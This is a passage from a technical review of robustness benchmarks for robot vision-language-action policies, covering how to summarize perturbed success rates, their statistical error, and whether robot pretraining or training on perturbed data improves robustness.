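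The difficulty labels don't match the published scores of the four reference models. The release gives no level for 121 tasks. For the other 9,909, the number of tasks at each level implies that the models succeeded in 48.6% of their attempts on average. Their published scores average 56.9%, and the missing labels are too few to explain the gap. The labels must come from different runs, different versions of the models or a different rule from the one in the paper. They still sort tasks roughly from easy to hard, as shown by SimpleMemVLA's scores, which fall steadily as the level rises, but a level shouldn't be read as an exact count of the models that failed.

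## Summary scores and their statistical error

LIBERO-MOR's 22 perturbations at three strengths produce 66 perturbed success rates for each model. To rank models, researchers have to reduce these to one or two numbers, and different ways of doing so can produce different rankings.

### Absolute drop, relative robustness and percentage change

If S_clean is the clean success rate and S_pert the perturbed one, the absolute drop is S_clean − S_pert and relative robustness is S_pert / S_clean. A third measure expresses the same information as relative robustness in another form:

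percentage change = 100 · (S_pert − S_clean) / S_clean

A relative robustness of 0.8 is a percentage change of −20%.

Pumacay and colleagues rank policies on The Colosseum's leaderboard by the percentage change in success rate under perturbation. If one policy falls from 10% to 9% and another from 80% to 64%, the first ranks higher (−10% against −20%), although the second succeeds about seven times as often under perturbation. The absolute drop favours the weak policy even more, because a policy that starts at 10% can't lose more than 10 points. Neither measure is much use without the underlying success rates.

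Averaging each task's percentage change also gives a lot of weight to tasks that a policy rarely completes, such as block-sliding for PerAct in The Colosseum. LIBERO-MOR avoids this by averaging the success rates before calculating the percentage change.

### Corruption error and the reference model

Image recognition has older measures for the same problem. In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) used the test photographs of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images. They applied 15 corruptions, such as fog, blur and JPEG compression, at five levels of severity each. Their benchmark, ImageNet-C, counts errors instead of successes.

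Let E(s,c) be a model's error rate under corruption c at severity s, and E_ref(s,c) the error rate of a fixed reference model on the same images. The corruption error is

CE(c) = Σ_s E(s,c) / Σ_s E_ref(s,c)

and the mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average of CE(c) over the 15 corruptions. The reference is AlexNet, an early image-recognition network, which therefore scores exactly 100%. A lower score is better.

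Fog often hides an object more than a change in brightness does, so most models make more errors in fog. Dividing each model's errors by those of AlexNet, the reference model, stops the hardest corruptions from dominating the average. It also gives an extra point of error more weight on corruptions where AlexNet does well.

A model can have a low mCE simply because it makes few errors on clean images. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore define a second measure that subtracts the clean error:

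relative CE(c) = Σ_s [E(s,c) − E_clean] / Σ_s [E_ref(s,c) − E_ref,clean]

The relative mCE is the average over corruptions. It corresponds to a model's absolute drop in performance divided by the reference model's drop. Relative robustness, despite the similar name, divides by the model's own clean success rate.

mCE and relative mCE can support quite different conclusions. ResNet-50, a later network than AlexNet, has a clean error of 23.9% compared with AlexNet's 43.5%, and its mCE is 76.7%. Yet Hendrycks and Dietterich found no real improvement in relative mCE from AlexNet to the ResNet models, and possibly a slight decline in robustness. The newer networks made fewer errors under corruption mainly because they made fewer errors in general.

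Some image researchers report the unadjusted average error as well as the mCE. *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020), for example, lists both, so readers can see how much the reference model affects the score. The Colosseum, LIBERO-Plus and LIBERO-MOR don't divide by a reference model's errors.

### How the ranking changes in LIBERO-MOR

The table shows Chen and colleagues' overall results for seven models in percent, with the drop in percentage points. AVA-VLA uses the history of the task to direct its visual attention, and CogACT generates its movements with a separate diffusion network. The last two columns illustrate the corruption-error formulas by applying them to the overall success rates, with π0.5 as the reference. These values are not from LIBERO-MOR.

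| Model | Clean | Perturbed | Drop | Relative robustness | CE | Relative CE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 97.00 | 62.68 | 34.32 | 64.62 | 100 | 100 |
| TBD-VLA | 95.50 | 59.50 | 36.00 | 62.30 | 109 | 105 |
| CogACT | 94.00 | 58.33 | 35.67 | 62.06 | 112 | 104 |
| GR00T-N1.7 | 95.00 | 57.38 | 37.62 | 60.40 | 114 | 110 |
| AVA-VLA | 95.00 | 49.67 | 45.33 | 52.29 | 135 | 132 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 92.50 | 48.64 | 43.86 | 52.58 | 138 | 128 |
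| UniVLA | 79.00 | 39.68 | 39.32 | 50.23 | 162 | 115 |

UniVLA loses fewer points than OpenVLA-OFT (39.3 versus 43.9) but keeps a smaller share of its clean success rate (50.2% versus 52.6%). It ranks fifth by absolute drop and last by relative robustness. TBD-VLA and CogACT also swap places between the two measures.

OpenVLA-OFT has the lower corruption error (CE), and UniVLA has the lower relative CE. When computed on aggregates, these scores give no new ranking, because CE always ranks models in the same order as perturbed success, and relative CE in the same order as the absolute drop. The choice of reference model affects the order only when a ratio is computed separately for each perturbation. Chen and colleagues publish enough detail for that calculation. With π0.5 as the reference, the mCE over all 22 perturbations is 145% for OpenVLA-OFT and 171% for UniVLA, and the relative mCE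 is 136% and 118%, respectively.

The size of the gap between two models depends on the baseline, although Hendrycks and Dietterich remark that "any baseline will do". With OpenVLA-OFT as the baseline, its own relative mCE is 100% by definition and UniVLA's is 96%. The order is the same as before, but the gap shrinks from 18 points to 4.

π0.5 is also an awkward reference. Its average error is 16.5% with extra objects on the table and 66.8% under defocus blur, so a point of error in the extra-object test counts about four times as much. The extra-object test is the one where π0.5 improved as the table became more crowded, which nobody has explained. The most doubtful result therefore gets the most weight.

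Ranking the models by how many times higher their failure rate becomes would give yet another order, with π0.5, the best model in the table, in last place. Its failure rate rises from 3% to 37%, about twelvefold, while UniVLA's rises from 21% to 60%, less than threefold.

The perturbed success rate is the most relevant of these numbers for choosing a policy, provided the perturbations resemble the ones the robot will meet. The drop and the ratio are more useful for studying what a perturbation does. LIBERO-MOR's figures need some caution for either purpose, because nearly every perturbed score includes the unexplained loss that appears even under faint image noise.

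### How much each perturbation counts

An overall score also depends on the weights. *RoboSeed*, an evaluation framework for robot models, distinguishes two averages. If s_t is the number of successes in group t, n_t the number of episodes in it and T the number of groups, then

macro-average = (1/T) · Σ_t (s_t / n_t)

micro-average = Σ_t s_t / Σ_t n_t

The macro-average weights every group equally, and the micro-average weights every episode equally. They can differ when the groups have different sizes.

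LIBERO-Plus reports a micro-average, which gives OpenVLA-OFT a total of 69.6%, while the plain mean of the model's seven factor scores is 71.4%. The mean is higher because lighting and background, where OpenVLA-OFT does best, have only 1,142 and 1,076 tasks, compared with about 1,500 to 1,600 for each of the other factors. These task counts are a by-product of the filtering and rebalancing and don't reflect how often a robot would meet new lighting or a moved camera.

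For the ten models in LIBERO-Plus, the choice between the plain mean and the published total makes little difference. The plain mean is higher for every model, by 0.6 to 2.9 points, and the models' order is the same.

The choice of weights changes the order of models in LIBERO-MOR. Each of the 22 perturbations counts equally, but ten affect vision and only two affect the environment, so vision makes up 45% of the score. UniVLA is especially weak on vision, where it keeps 39.5% of its clean success. If all five domains had the same weight, UniVLA's relative robustness would be 56.0% and OpenVLA-OFT's 54.3%, which would reverse their order on that measure.

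A single perturbation can visibly change a summary score. One of LIBERO-MOR's language tests adds irrelevant clauses to the instruction, and OpenVLA-OFT succeeds in only 0.3% of those episodes. Without that test, the difference between OpenVLA-OFT's absolute drop and UniVLA's would shrink from 4.5 points to 1.7.

In principle, the right weights would reflect how often each perturbation occurs in the real world. Hendrycks and Dietterich define corruption robustness this way, as average accuracy when corruptions occur at their real-world frequencies. Nobody has good figures for those frequencies for robots, and they would differ between a warehouse and a kitchen. Chen and colleagues similarly note that a robot with frequent communication delays needs a different profile from one with poor visibility.

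### Worst cases and severity curves

Averages can hide a complete failure. A worst-case score instead takes the lowest success rate over a set of perturbations:

S_worst = min over c and s of S(s,c)

In LIBERO-MOR, π0.5 leads on every average in the table but never succeeds under the strongest defocus blur. TBD-VLA's lowest score is 0.5%, when all proprioception is missing, and GR00T-N1.7's lowest is 16.5%, when gripper-pose readings are noisiest. A team that needs a robot to succeed at least some of the time under every fault might prefer GR00T-N1.7, even though it ranks fourth by average perturbed success.

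The worst-case score depends heavily on the settings tested. If the testers had stopped at a milder blur, π0.5's worst score would be much higher. The lowest of 66 estimates also tends to be too low, because chance probably lowered it. This bias is a minor concern with zero successes in 200 episodes, but it would be serious with 25 episodes.

The area under a severity curve measures the average success rate over a range of perturbation strengths, so a policy scores higher if it fails only at the stronger ones. LIBERO-MOR's mean over three levels and the corruption error's sum over five levels are rough versions of this measure.

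Levels are rarely evenly spaced, however. Under motion blur, π0.5 succeeds in 65.0%, 34.5% and 0.5% of episodes with smears of 5, 9 and 15 pixels. The plain mean is 33.3%. Joining the points with straight lines and dividing the area by the 10-pixel range gives

[4 · (65.0 + 34.5)/2 + 6 · (34.5 + 0.5)/2] / 10 = 30.4%

The difference is small here, but it grows when one gap between levels is much wider than the others. The area also depends on where the range begins and ends, so areas from two benchmarks are comparable only if both benchmarks use the same physical range.

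### How many episodes a score needs

A success rate from a limited number of episodes is an estimate. If the true rate is p and the n episodes are independent, the usual 95% margin of error is

±1.96 · √(p(1 − p)/n)

| Episodes | Success rate | Margin (points) | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 50% | ±20 | One task under one factor in The Colosseum |
| 200 | 50% | ±7 | One perturbation at one strength in LIBERO-MOR |
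| 600 | 50% | ±4 | One perturbation at all three strengths in LIBERO-MOR |
| 1,599 | 56.4% | ±2.4 | OpenVLA-OFT's camera score in LIBERO-Plus |
| 10,030 | 70% | ±0.9 | A total score in LIBERO-Plus |

The margin for a difference between two scores is larger. With 25 episodes in each condition and success near 50%, it is about ±28 points, so a fall from 60% to 40% on one task could easily be chance. Averaging over The Colosseum's 20 tasks gives 500 episodes per condition and a much smaller margin, but the changes of less than two points in PerAct's and RVT's averages when the cameras moved are still well within it.

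Large benchmarks also make so many comparisons that some scores will appear to change by chance. If none of 235 perturbed scores had really changed, about 12 would still fall outside their 95% margins.

The formula also breaks down near 0% and 100%. After no successes in 25 episodes it gives a margin of zero, as if the policy could never succeed. *RoboSeed* uses the Wilson interval, which avoids this. With p̂ as the measured rate and z = 1.96, its limits are

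[p̂ + z²/(2n) ± z · √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

For 0 out of 25, the interval is 0% to 13%, so The Colosseum's zeros are compatible with a policy that succeeds in one in eight attempts. For 0 out of 200, the interval is 0% to 1.9%.

Ratios are especially uncertain when the clean score is low. If a policy succeeds in 20 of 200 clean episodes, its clean rate is 10%, with a margin of error of about 4 percentage points. A perturbed score of 5% could then mean a relative robustness from 0.35 to 0.85, even before counting the error in the perturbed score.

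In LIBERO-MOR, OpenVLA-OFT and UniVLA each have 13,200 perturbed episodes but only 200 clean ones, so their clean success rates have margins of error of about ±4 and ±6 points. If all the episodes were independent, the 4.5-point difference between their drops in success would have a margin of about ±7 points, and the 2.3-point difference in relative robustness would have a margin of about ±4. The two measures rank the models differently, but neither difference is large enough to show which model loses more. Chen and colleagues don't report confidence intervals.

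The episodes aren't fully independent either. LIBERO-MOR's 13,200 perturbed episodes reuse the same 200 pairs of task and starting state, and LIBERO-Plus has 10,030 variants of only 40 tasks. The ±0.9 margin for a LIBERO-Plus total applies to those 40 tasks. For predicting success on other household tasks, the sample size is 40. If success rates differed between tasks with a standard deviation of 20 points, the margin for the average would be about ±6 points, however many variants each task had.

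One way to account for this is to resample whole groups of related episodes instead of individual episodes. *Adapting Vision-Language-Action Models to Unknown Visual Disruptions During Execution* (2026) does this for its measurements of how a policy's actions change, using each task and episode as a group.

### Why more episodes don't cover differences between training runs

These margins describe one trained policy with fixed weights. Retraining it with the same data and settings would produce different weights, because the examples would come in a different random order, and the new policy might fail under different perturbations. Running more episodes with the original weights would not show how the retrained policy performs.

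If success rates differ between training runs with a standard deviation σ, and the testers evaluate k runs for n episodes each, the standard error of the average is roughly

√(σ²/k + p(1 − p)/(k·n))

Suppose σ is 4 points and p is 70%. One run tested on 10,030 tasks has a margin of about ±8 points, almost all of it from variation between training runs. Splitting the same number of episodes across five runs, with 2,006 tasks each, reduces the margin to about ±4 points. In practice σ is unknown, and estimating it from a few runs widens the margin.

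Few papers train a large VLA five times, probably because it is expensive. The five seeds in LIBERO-MOR set the starting conditions of the episodes and are easy to mistake for training seeds, but each model has only one set of weights. *RoboSeed* requires at least three training seeds before attributing an improvement to a particular component.

Results from a single training run are enough for someone who wants to download those exact weights, but they are much weaker evidence that one architecture or training method is more robust than another.

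Some evidence suggests that scores can differ greatly between sets of weights. The two published scores for π0 under LIBERO-Plus camera changes are 13.8% and 61.0%. Chance in the episodes can't explain this gap, since the lower score has a sampling margin of less than 2 points. The set-ups may also have differed, so the gap isn't an estimate of σ, but it shows that a score with a narrow sampling margin can still be far from another published score for the same model.

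Rerunning the same weights adds a smaller amount of variation. *RoboSeed*'s LIBERO-Plus results included duplicates for 101 tasks, and the two attempts had different outcomes in three of them. Counting all three as successes instead of failures raises the total only from 80.01% to 80.04%.

### What pairing gains

A tester can reduce the error in a drop by pairing each perturbed episode with a clean one that has the same task and starting state. Let b be the share of pairs in which the policy succeeds in the clean episode and fails in the perturbed one, and c the share in which the reverse happens. Pairs with the same outcome in both episodes cancel out, so

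drop = b − c

standard error = √([b + c − (b − c)²]/n)

Suppose a policy is tested on 200 pairs of episodes and succeeds in 90% of the clean episodes and 70% of the perturbed ones. In 22% of pairs it succeeds only in the clean episode (b), and in 2% only in the perturbed one (c). The drop is 20 points, with a margin of ±6.2 points. With unpaired episodes the margin would be ±7.6 points, and matching the paired margin would take about 300 episodes in each condition.

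Pairing narrows the margin of error less when a policy nearly always succeeds in the clean condition, because there are few clean failures from which to identify hard starting states. π0.5 succeeds in 97% of clean episodes in LIBERO-MOR, so perfect pairing of separate clean and perturbed episodes would narrow the margin for its overall scores by at most about 7%.

Pairing also rules out differences in object placement, whatever the clean score. LIBERO-MOR gets this benefit, but it compares all 66 settings with the same 200 clean episodes. If a model was unlucky in those episodes, all 66 of its measured drops are too small, and averaging over the perturbations doesn't remove the error.

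Testers can also compare policies on matched episodes. In *Adapting Vision-Language-Action Models to Unknown Visual Disruptions During Execution*, all methods built on the same model start from the same 20 states per task, and the image corruption begins at the same moment. A comparison of two methods then depends only on the episodes where one succeeds and the other fails. This would also help in LIBERO-Plus, where OpenVLA-OFT and RIPT-VLA attempted the same tasks and are only 1.2 points apart. If their episodes were independent, that gap would be just inside the margin of error of ±1.3. Counting the tasks that only one of them solved could settle whether the gap is more than chance, at least for those two sets of weights.

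## Comparisons between models: does large-scale pretraining help?

If pretraining makes policies robust, perturbations should reduce the performance of pretrained models less than that of models trained from scratch. This expectation combines three claims. The first is that pretraining on images and text helps, because the data include bowls of many colours and many ways of asking for one. The second is that pretraining on robot data helps, because the data include arm movements in many rooms, filmed from many angles. The third is that these benefits persist after fine-tuning on a small set of clean demonstrations, which could overwrite what the model learned in pretraining.

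Testing any of these claims properly requires two policies that differ only in pretraining, but most published comparisons use policies that also differ in size, cameras or fine-tuning.

### ACT and π0.5 in Colosseum V2

Colosseum V2 compares a small policy trained from scratch with a large pretrained one. Of its 28 tasks, 16 use one Panda arm and 12 use two arms on opposite sides of a shared workspace. The tasks range from lifting a cube to hammering a nail and putting the cap on a pen. Eleven of the 19 perturbations are visual, four change the instruction, three change objects' size or starting pose, and one applies everything at once.

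Morgan and colleagues trained ACT and fine-tuned π0.5 on the same 100 clean demonstrations per task, using separate policies for one-arm and two-arm tasks. The table gives the average success rate (%) on clean tasks and the average losses they report.

| | ACT, one arm | π0.5, one arm | ACT, two arms | π0.5, two arms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean success | 29.2 | 21.2 | 44.5 | 12.6 |
| Loss under visual changes | 28.6 | 7.7 | 29.1 | 9.9 |
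| Loss with a reworded instruction | 0.3 | 19.2 | 0.6 | 24.0 |

Morgan and colleagues suggest that π0.5 loses less performance under visual changes because of its pretraining and its larger image encoder, which has about 400 million parameters compared with 11 million in ACT's. The experiment can't separate these two explanations.

The paper doesn't always state whether a loss is in percentage points or relative to the clean success rate. For reworded instructions, Morgan and colleagues describe the loss for π0.5 with two arms as 24.0% in one place and as a relative loss of 63.6% in another. The two figures agree if the first is in percentage points and the policy's clean success rate was about 38% (24.0 / 0.636). The visual losses are therefore probably in points too, which fits the paper's chart of unnormalized success rates. At least one other figure, the 51.4% loss for the same policy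 with randomized starting poses, must be relative, because a success rate of 38% can't fall by 51 points.

That 38% clean rate is three times the 12.6% in the table because the chart's averages exclude tasks with less than 10% clean success. The success rates of all twelve tasks add up to about 151 percentage points (12 × 12.6), enough for only four tasks averaging 38%. The two-arm results for π0.5 therefore seem to come from about four tasks, which may not be the ones in ACT's average.

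π0.5's low clean scores also make its losses in points look small. On the tasks that count, its visual loss with two arms is about 26% in relative terms (9.9 / 38). ACT's is between 29% and 65%, since its clean average on the tasks that count must lie between 44.5% and 100%. ACT still loses more, but the true gap could be much smaller than the threefold difference in points.

ACT also remains the more successful policy on the two-arm tasks. Even after losing 29 points, it would average at least 15%, which is more than π0.5 achieves without any perturbation. Despite its fragility, ACT is therefore the better choice of the two for a two-armed robot.

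π0.5's low clean scores may partly reflect how little fine-tuning it received. Its one-arm version took 500,000 training steps with 4 examples each, or 2 million examples. ACT took 130,000 steps with 256 examples each, or 33 million. For two arms, the totals are 1 million and 59 million. Morgan and colleagues list these differences as a possible cause of the gap in clean success, along with overfitting by ACT. A longer fine-tuning run might raise π0.5's clean scores and lower its robustness, or raise both.

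### Instructions

ACT's success hardly changes under any of the four language perturbations, almost certainly because it doesn't use the instruction. This appears as robustness in the table, but it isn't a useful kind of robustness.

For π0.5 with two arms, the relative loss is 63.6% with a reworded instruction, 72.2% with no instruction, 87.8% with an instruction for a different task and 91.2% with random English words. Morgan and colleagues read this as a steady decline as the input moves away from the training data. But a policy that correctly followed an instruction for a different task would also score zero, so the 87.8% loss is not a sign of fragility. Rewording is the fair test because it leaves the task unchanged.

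π0.5's poor result on that test is evidence against the third claim. Its language model must have seen countless paraphrases in pretraining, and after fine-tuning a paraphrase still cost it most of its successes. On LIBERO-Plus, by contrast, *ΔWAM* lists π0.5 at 96.9% on clean tasks and 85.6% with rewritten instructions, a relative loss of only 12%. Both results start from the same pretrained model, so the difference must come from the fine-tuning, the tasks or the rewordings. LIBERO is also the easier test here, since most of its scenes give the task away.

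### Generalist policies in RoboLab

The third claim matters less if nobody fine-tunes the policy on the simulated tasks. *RoboLab* (Yang, Dagli and colleagues, 2026) tested five policies on 120 simulated tasks, with ten attempts per policy at each task. The policies had learned only from real robots, and all had been fine-tuned on DROID, a large collection of real demonstrations.

| Policy | Success (%) |
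|---|---|
| π0.5 | 28.0 |
| π0-FAST | 15.5 |
| GR00T N1.6 | 7.2 |
| π0 | 5.0 |
| PaliGemma | 3.4 |

The three π models start from PaliGemma, which was pretrained on images and text, and were also pretrained on robot data before DROID. PaliGemma without this robot pretraining scores 3.4%, compared with 28.0% for π0.5, which suggests that robot pretraining helps a lot. But π0 also had that kind of pretraining and scores only 5.0%, so robot data alone can't explain π0.5's lead. π0-FAST, with pretraining similar to π0's, succeeds three times as often as π0.

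The perturbation tests in RoboLab are much smaller. They use only two simple tasks, putting a banana in a bowl and putting a banana and a cube in a bowl. Yang and colleagues report that new backgrounds and table textures lowered success by less than 5%, but this is hard to check because their table has no unperturbed row. π0.5 succeeds in 85.0% of episodes with new backgrounds and 87.5% with new table textures, compared with 95.0% when the objects start up to 10 centimetres from their usual places. If its unperturbed rate is at least 95%, new backgrounds lowered its success by at least 10 points and new table textures by at least 7.5.

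The claim that the models are also robust to lighting, with 90 to 100% success, holds for π0.5 but not for π0, which scores 0% with strong shadows, 0% with overexposed images and 70% in dim light. Pretraining on robot data therefore doesn't guarantee this kind of robustness either.

The camera results fill a gap left by LIBERO-Plus, which never moves the wrist camera. The table gives success rates in percent.

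| Camera moved | π0.5 | π0-FAST | π0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| External | 85.0 | 45.0 | 50.0 |
| Wrist | 60.0 | 25.0 | 10.0 |

Yang and colleagues went further and estimated which camera displacements go with success. By Bayes' rule,

p(θ | success) ∝ p(success | θ) · p(θ)

where θ is the displacement and p(θ) describes the displacements they tried. They trained a neural network to approximate the left-hand side from the episodes. For the wrist camera, the result is a sharp peak near zero for every policy, so success mostly required the camera to stay near its normal position. For the external camera, the policies tolerated larger displacements.

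The scores are consistent with each cell having only 20 episodes, which would be too few to compare the two cameras for π0.5 alone. But all three policies succeeded more often with the external camera moved (60% of episodes overall) than with the wrist camera moved (32%). A likely reason is that the external cameras in DROID stood in many different places, while the wrist camera had a fixed mount. If so, pretraining protects a policy against the changes that its data contain, and a larger dataset with the same wrist mount wouldn't help when the wrist camera is moved.

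### How much scores differ when the pretraining is the same

OpenVLA is the best-known counterexample to the idea that pretraining on robot data makes a model robust. Fei and colleagues measured a total score of only 15.6% for it on LIBERO-Plus, compared with 69.6% for OpenVLA-OFT, which starts from the same pretrained weights.

The effect also appears with corrupted images. In *StableVLA* (2026), OpenVLA falls from an average of 69.8% on clean images to 10.2% at the strongest corruption, and OpenVLA-OFT falls from 95.6% to 58.9%. OpenVLA's low scores therefore show only that its fine-tuning made little use of its pretraining, not that the pretraining was useless.

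Other models with shared pretraining also differ widely in robustness. *Faster-WAM* (2026) compares two models built on Wan2.2, a pretrained video generator with five billion parameters. FastWAM scores 51.5% on LIBERO-Plus, while Faster-WAM, which puts more of its capacity into the video network, scores 78.3%. The two perform about equally well on standard LIBERO.

The next table lists such pairs. The first two rows use the unweighted mean of the seven factor scores on the 14,000 LIBERO-Plus candidates, and the other rows use the reported totals.

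| What differs, with the same pretraining | Scores (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning method (OpenVLA and OpenVLA-OFT_w) | 16.1 and 59.7 | 43.6 |
| Wrist camera (OpenVLA-OFT_w and OpenVLA-OFT) | 59.7 and 72.9 | 13.2 |
| Fine-tuned version or test set-up (two results for π0) | 53.6 and 69.4 | 15.8 |
| Architecture (FastWAM and Faster-WAM) | 51.5 and 78.3 | 26.8 |

A gap of this size between a pretrained model and an unrelated model without pretraining could have nothing to do with pretraining. The models also differ in parameter count, though this is a poor predictor of robustness. TBD-VLA scores 83.0% with two billion parameters, while OpenVLA has seven billion.

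The training objective also matters. *What Matters for World Modeling in Vision-Language-Action Models?* (2026) compares a policy that learns only actions with four versions that also learn to predict what happens next. All four do better on LIBERO-Plus, and the added prediction task explains more of the gain than the added network capacity does.

### High scores without robot pretraining

Some policies do well on LIBERO-Plus without large-scale robot pretraining. In *Beyond Data Scaling* (2026), a baseline that fine-tunes the vision-language model Qwen3-VL directly on LIBERO reaches 75.0%. *Flex-π* (2026) reports 78.3% for another Qwen-based policy without its robot pretraining. Both scores are higher than OpenVLA-OFT's. *StarVLA-α* (2026) also reports strong results for a model trained only on standard LIBERO and attributes them to the model's vision-language backbone. These results only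 weakly support the first claim because the newer policies differ from OpenVLA-OFT in more than their backbones.

ΔWAM seems to make the strongest case against robot pretraining. It builds on Wan2.2 and has a reported total of 87.8%, 2.1 points above π0.5's. *ΔWAM* says the model reached this total without "large-scale embodied pretraining", meaning pretraining on a large body of robot data.

ΔWAM's listed total doesn't match its factor scores. Weighting the seven scores by the number of LIBERO-Plus tasks in each factor gives 82.8%. The same calculation for π0.5 gives 85.6%, close to its listed 85.7%, so the method isn't causing the mismatch. Unless the factor scores contain an error, ΔWAM is about three points behind π0.5.

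ΔWAM also used robot data. Its video network trained on 100 hours of robot video without action labels before learning the LIBERO tasks. A second video model with 16 billion parameters then predicted how small changes to an action would alter the scene, and training gave extra weight to the parts that changed. Without this extra weighting, ΔWAM still scores 79.0%, compared with 51.5% for FastWAM, whose design it largely follows. Most of the improvement therefore came from other changes, and the 100 hours of robot video may be an important one. The result suggests that a policy can score well without thousands of hours of recorded actions, but it doesn't show that pretraining is unnecessary.

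Tsagkas and colleagues suggest another explanation for robustness, based on how information travels through the network. Their model, w²VLA, handles objects and skills separately. It keeps its pretrained image and text encoders frozen and trains only 56 million parameters, with no robot pretraining. On LIBERO-Plus it loses 18.8 points, compared with 25.8 for OTTER, which uses the same frozen encoders but processes everything together.

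This advantage comes entirely from the language tests, where OTTER loses 56.6 points and w²VLA, with its standardized instructions, loses none. Across the other six factors, w²VLA loses an average of 22.0 points and OTTER 19.1. w²VLA loses 5 to 16 points less than OTTER under new lighting, new backgrounds and image noise, but it gets object outlines from the simulator, and these stay accurate however dark or noisy the image is. The LIBERO-Plus results are therefore poor evidence that routing makes a policy robust. The team's real-robot experiments with new combinations of skills and objects support the design much better.

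π0.5 loses less than either model, about 12 points, and its advantage over w²VLA is largest when the camera moves. Tsagkas and colleagues themselves suggest that pretraining w²VLA's action network on varied robot data could help with new viewpoints.

### Experiments that change only the pretraining

A few teams have come closer to a controlled comparison by fine-tuning the same model with and without robot pretraining. The pretrained model can do worse than its counterpart after identical fine-tuning, which *VLAFlow* (2026) calls "negative transfer".

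*TBD-VLA* (Lee, Kang and Kuo, 2026) pretrained a model on five open robot datasets and then fine-tuned it on standard LIBERO. The model's success rate on LIBERO-Plus was higher than that of a version without robot pretraining by 58.4 points with a moved camera, 28.3 with image noise and 25.2 with rewritten instructions. The camera result makes sense because standard LIBERO shows the scene from a fixed viewpoint, while the robot datasets show scenes from many. It also means that fine-tuning on one viewpoint didn't erase what the model had learned from the others.

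Han, Ruby and colleagues (2026), in *ZERITH V2.5*, report an even larger overall effect for a model built on Wan2.2. With full robot pretraining on 10,000 hours of real-robot data, success on LIBERO-Plus rose from 57.2% to 93.7%, and an intermediate configuration scored 79.2%. Clean success rose only from 94.7% to 98.95%, so standard LIBERO would have shown little of the benefit. These are single training runs reported by the model's developer, but the 36.5-point gain is more than twice the gap between the two published totals for π0.

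The same report shows that changing the training recipe can improve robustness without more data. Han and colleagues kept the demonstrations and the 30,000 training steps fixed, but used the first 3,000 steps only to teach the video network to predict what happens next in the LIBERO scenes. This raised success on LIBERO-Plus by 17.6 to 19.2 points across three versions of the model, each trained with three seeds. Ordinary training scored lower even after 50,000 steps. The gain disappeared when they put the adapted weights only in the network that produces the actions.

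*Beyond Data Scaling* reports a smaller gain from robot pretraining. Continued training on robot data, with image captions mixed in to preserve the model's earlier knowledge, raised the Qwen3-VL policy from 75.0% to 82.6%. The largest gains were again in the camera, starting-pose, noise and layout tests. Part of the 7.6-point gain could reflect differences between training runs, and the captions make it harder to credit the robot data alone.

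In *Robust-WAM* (2026), a model without video pretraining falls from 90.6% on clean tasks to 45.5% on LIBERO-Plus, while a video-pretrained model falls from 97.3% to 80.9%. As with ACT and π0.5, this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of pretraining, because the models differ in other ways and the second also uses the paper's own training method.

Together, the controlled comparisons are fairly good evidence for the second claim, at least for camera changes. They also support the third, provided the fine-tuning suits the model. OpenVLA failed almost completely when the camera was moved, which shows that a large and varied robot dataset doesn't guarantee that the benefit survives.

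The first claim has had less direct testing. None of these comparisons trains the same VLA once from a pretrained vision-language model and once from random weights, which would be a clean experiment. In Factor World, the CLIP encoder helped with new object textures but little with other changes. When Tsagkas and colleagues replaced OTTER's CLIP encoder with MetaCLIP 2, a newer encoder with better image and text pretraining, success rose from 71.2% to 77.2% without perturbations but only from 50.8% to 51.4% on LIBERO-Plus.

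## Training on perturbed data and what a higher score then means

Pretraining gives a policy varied experience before it learns the test tasks. A more direct method is to add the perturbations to the demonstrations of the test tasks. This can raise a benchmark score a lot, but the score of a policy trained with moved cameras isn't directly comparable to the score of one trained without them.

### Unfamiliar scenes and harder scenes

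A policy can fail in a perturbed scene because the scene is unlike its training data, or because the task has become harder. Training on perturbed scenes removes much of the unfamiliarity, so it gives a rough idea of how much each cause matters.

Pumacay and colleagues trained a second copy of PerAct on The Colosseum, again with 100 demonstrations per task, but with every factor switched on in both the demonstrations and the test. The original copy had succeeded in 34.5% of clean episodes and 6.4% of episodes with all factors on. They report that training on perturbed scenes raised the second figure by 21.1%. This seems most likely to mean percentage points, since they also describe 6.4% as "28.1% lower" than 34.5%. On that reading, the second copy reached 27.5%, whereas a relative rise of 21.1% would have taken it only to 7.8%.

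Training on perturbed scenes recovered about three quarters of the performance that PerAct lost under combined perturbations, so most of its sharp drop came from unfamiliarity. Pumacay and colleagues stress the remaining quarter and conclude that the perturbations also make the tasks harder, even for a policy trained on them.

That is plausible, since some of the factors change the size of the objects, but there is another explanation for the missing 7 points. The clean demonstrations of a task show the same room in the same colours, while each perturbed one has a different mixture of colours, textures, lighting and sizes, so the second copy had to learn more from the same number of demonstrations. The gap is also only slightly larger than its sampling margin of about ±6 points, and each copy comes from a single training run. Training on 500 or 1,000 perturbed demonstrations per task would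 help to distinguish the two explanations. If success rose to the clean level, the problem was a lack of data, and if it levelled off below that, the tasks are harder.

### What the LIBERO-Plus training set contains

Fei and colleagues built a much larger set for LIBERO-Plus by replaying LIBERO's recorded movements in altered scenes. They collected 22,400 trajectories, 2,400 with extra objects and 4,000 for each of five other changes (background, lighting, camera view, instruction and image noise), and kept more than 20,000 after filtering. Standard LIBERO has 2,000 demonstrations for its 40 tasks, so each recording appears about ten times on average.

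The replay method limits what a policy can learn from the set. Every copy of a recording contains essentially the same movement, so the policy learns to make that movement in response to many different images. The set has no scenes in which the correct movement changes because the bowl has moved or the arm starts somewhere else.

The training scenes differ from the test scenes in their textures, extra objects, lighting and noise settings. The training camera angles differ from the test angles by 5 degrees, which is about 9 centimetres for a camera one metre from the scene. The test views span a much wider range, up to 75 degrees, so a policy can probably handle most of them by interpolating between training views. Fei and colleagues describe the test variations as "unseen", which is true of the exact settings, but the policy has trained on all 40 tasks and most of the kinds of change.

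They then trained OpenVLA-OFT on this set for another 100,000 steps, starting from its official weights. Later papers call the result OpenVLA-OFT+.

### Do the gains follow the trained factors?

The perturbed training data doesn't vary the arm's starting pose, which creates a natural experiment. Success from new starting poses should rise if perturbed training makes a policy more robust in general, and stay low if the policy learns to handle only the perturbations it was trained on.

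The table compares OpenVLA-OFT+ with OpenVLA-OFT_m, the version Fei and colleagues use as the baseline. Success rates are in percent. The last column shows the reduction in failure rate relative to the baseline, because a policy that already succeeds in 93% of episodes can gain at most 7 points.

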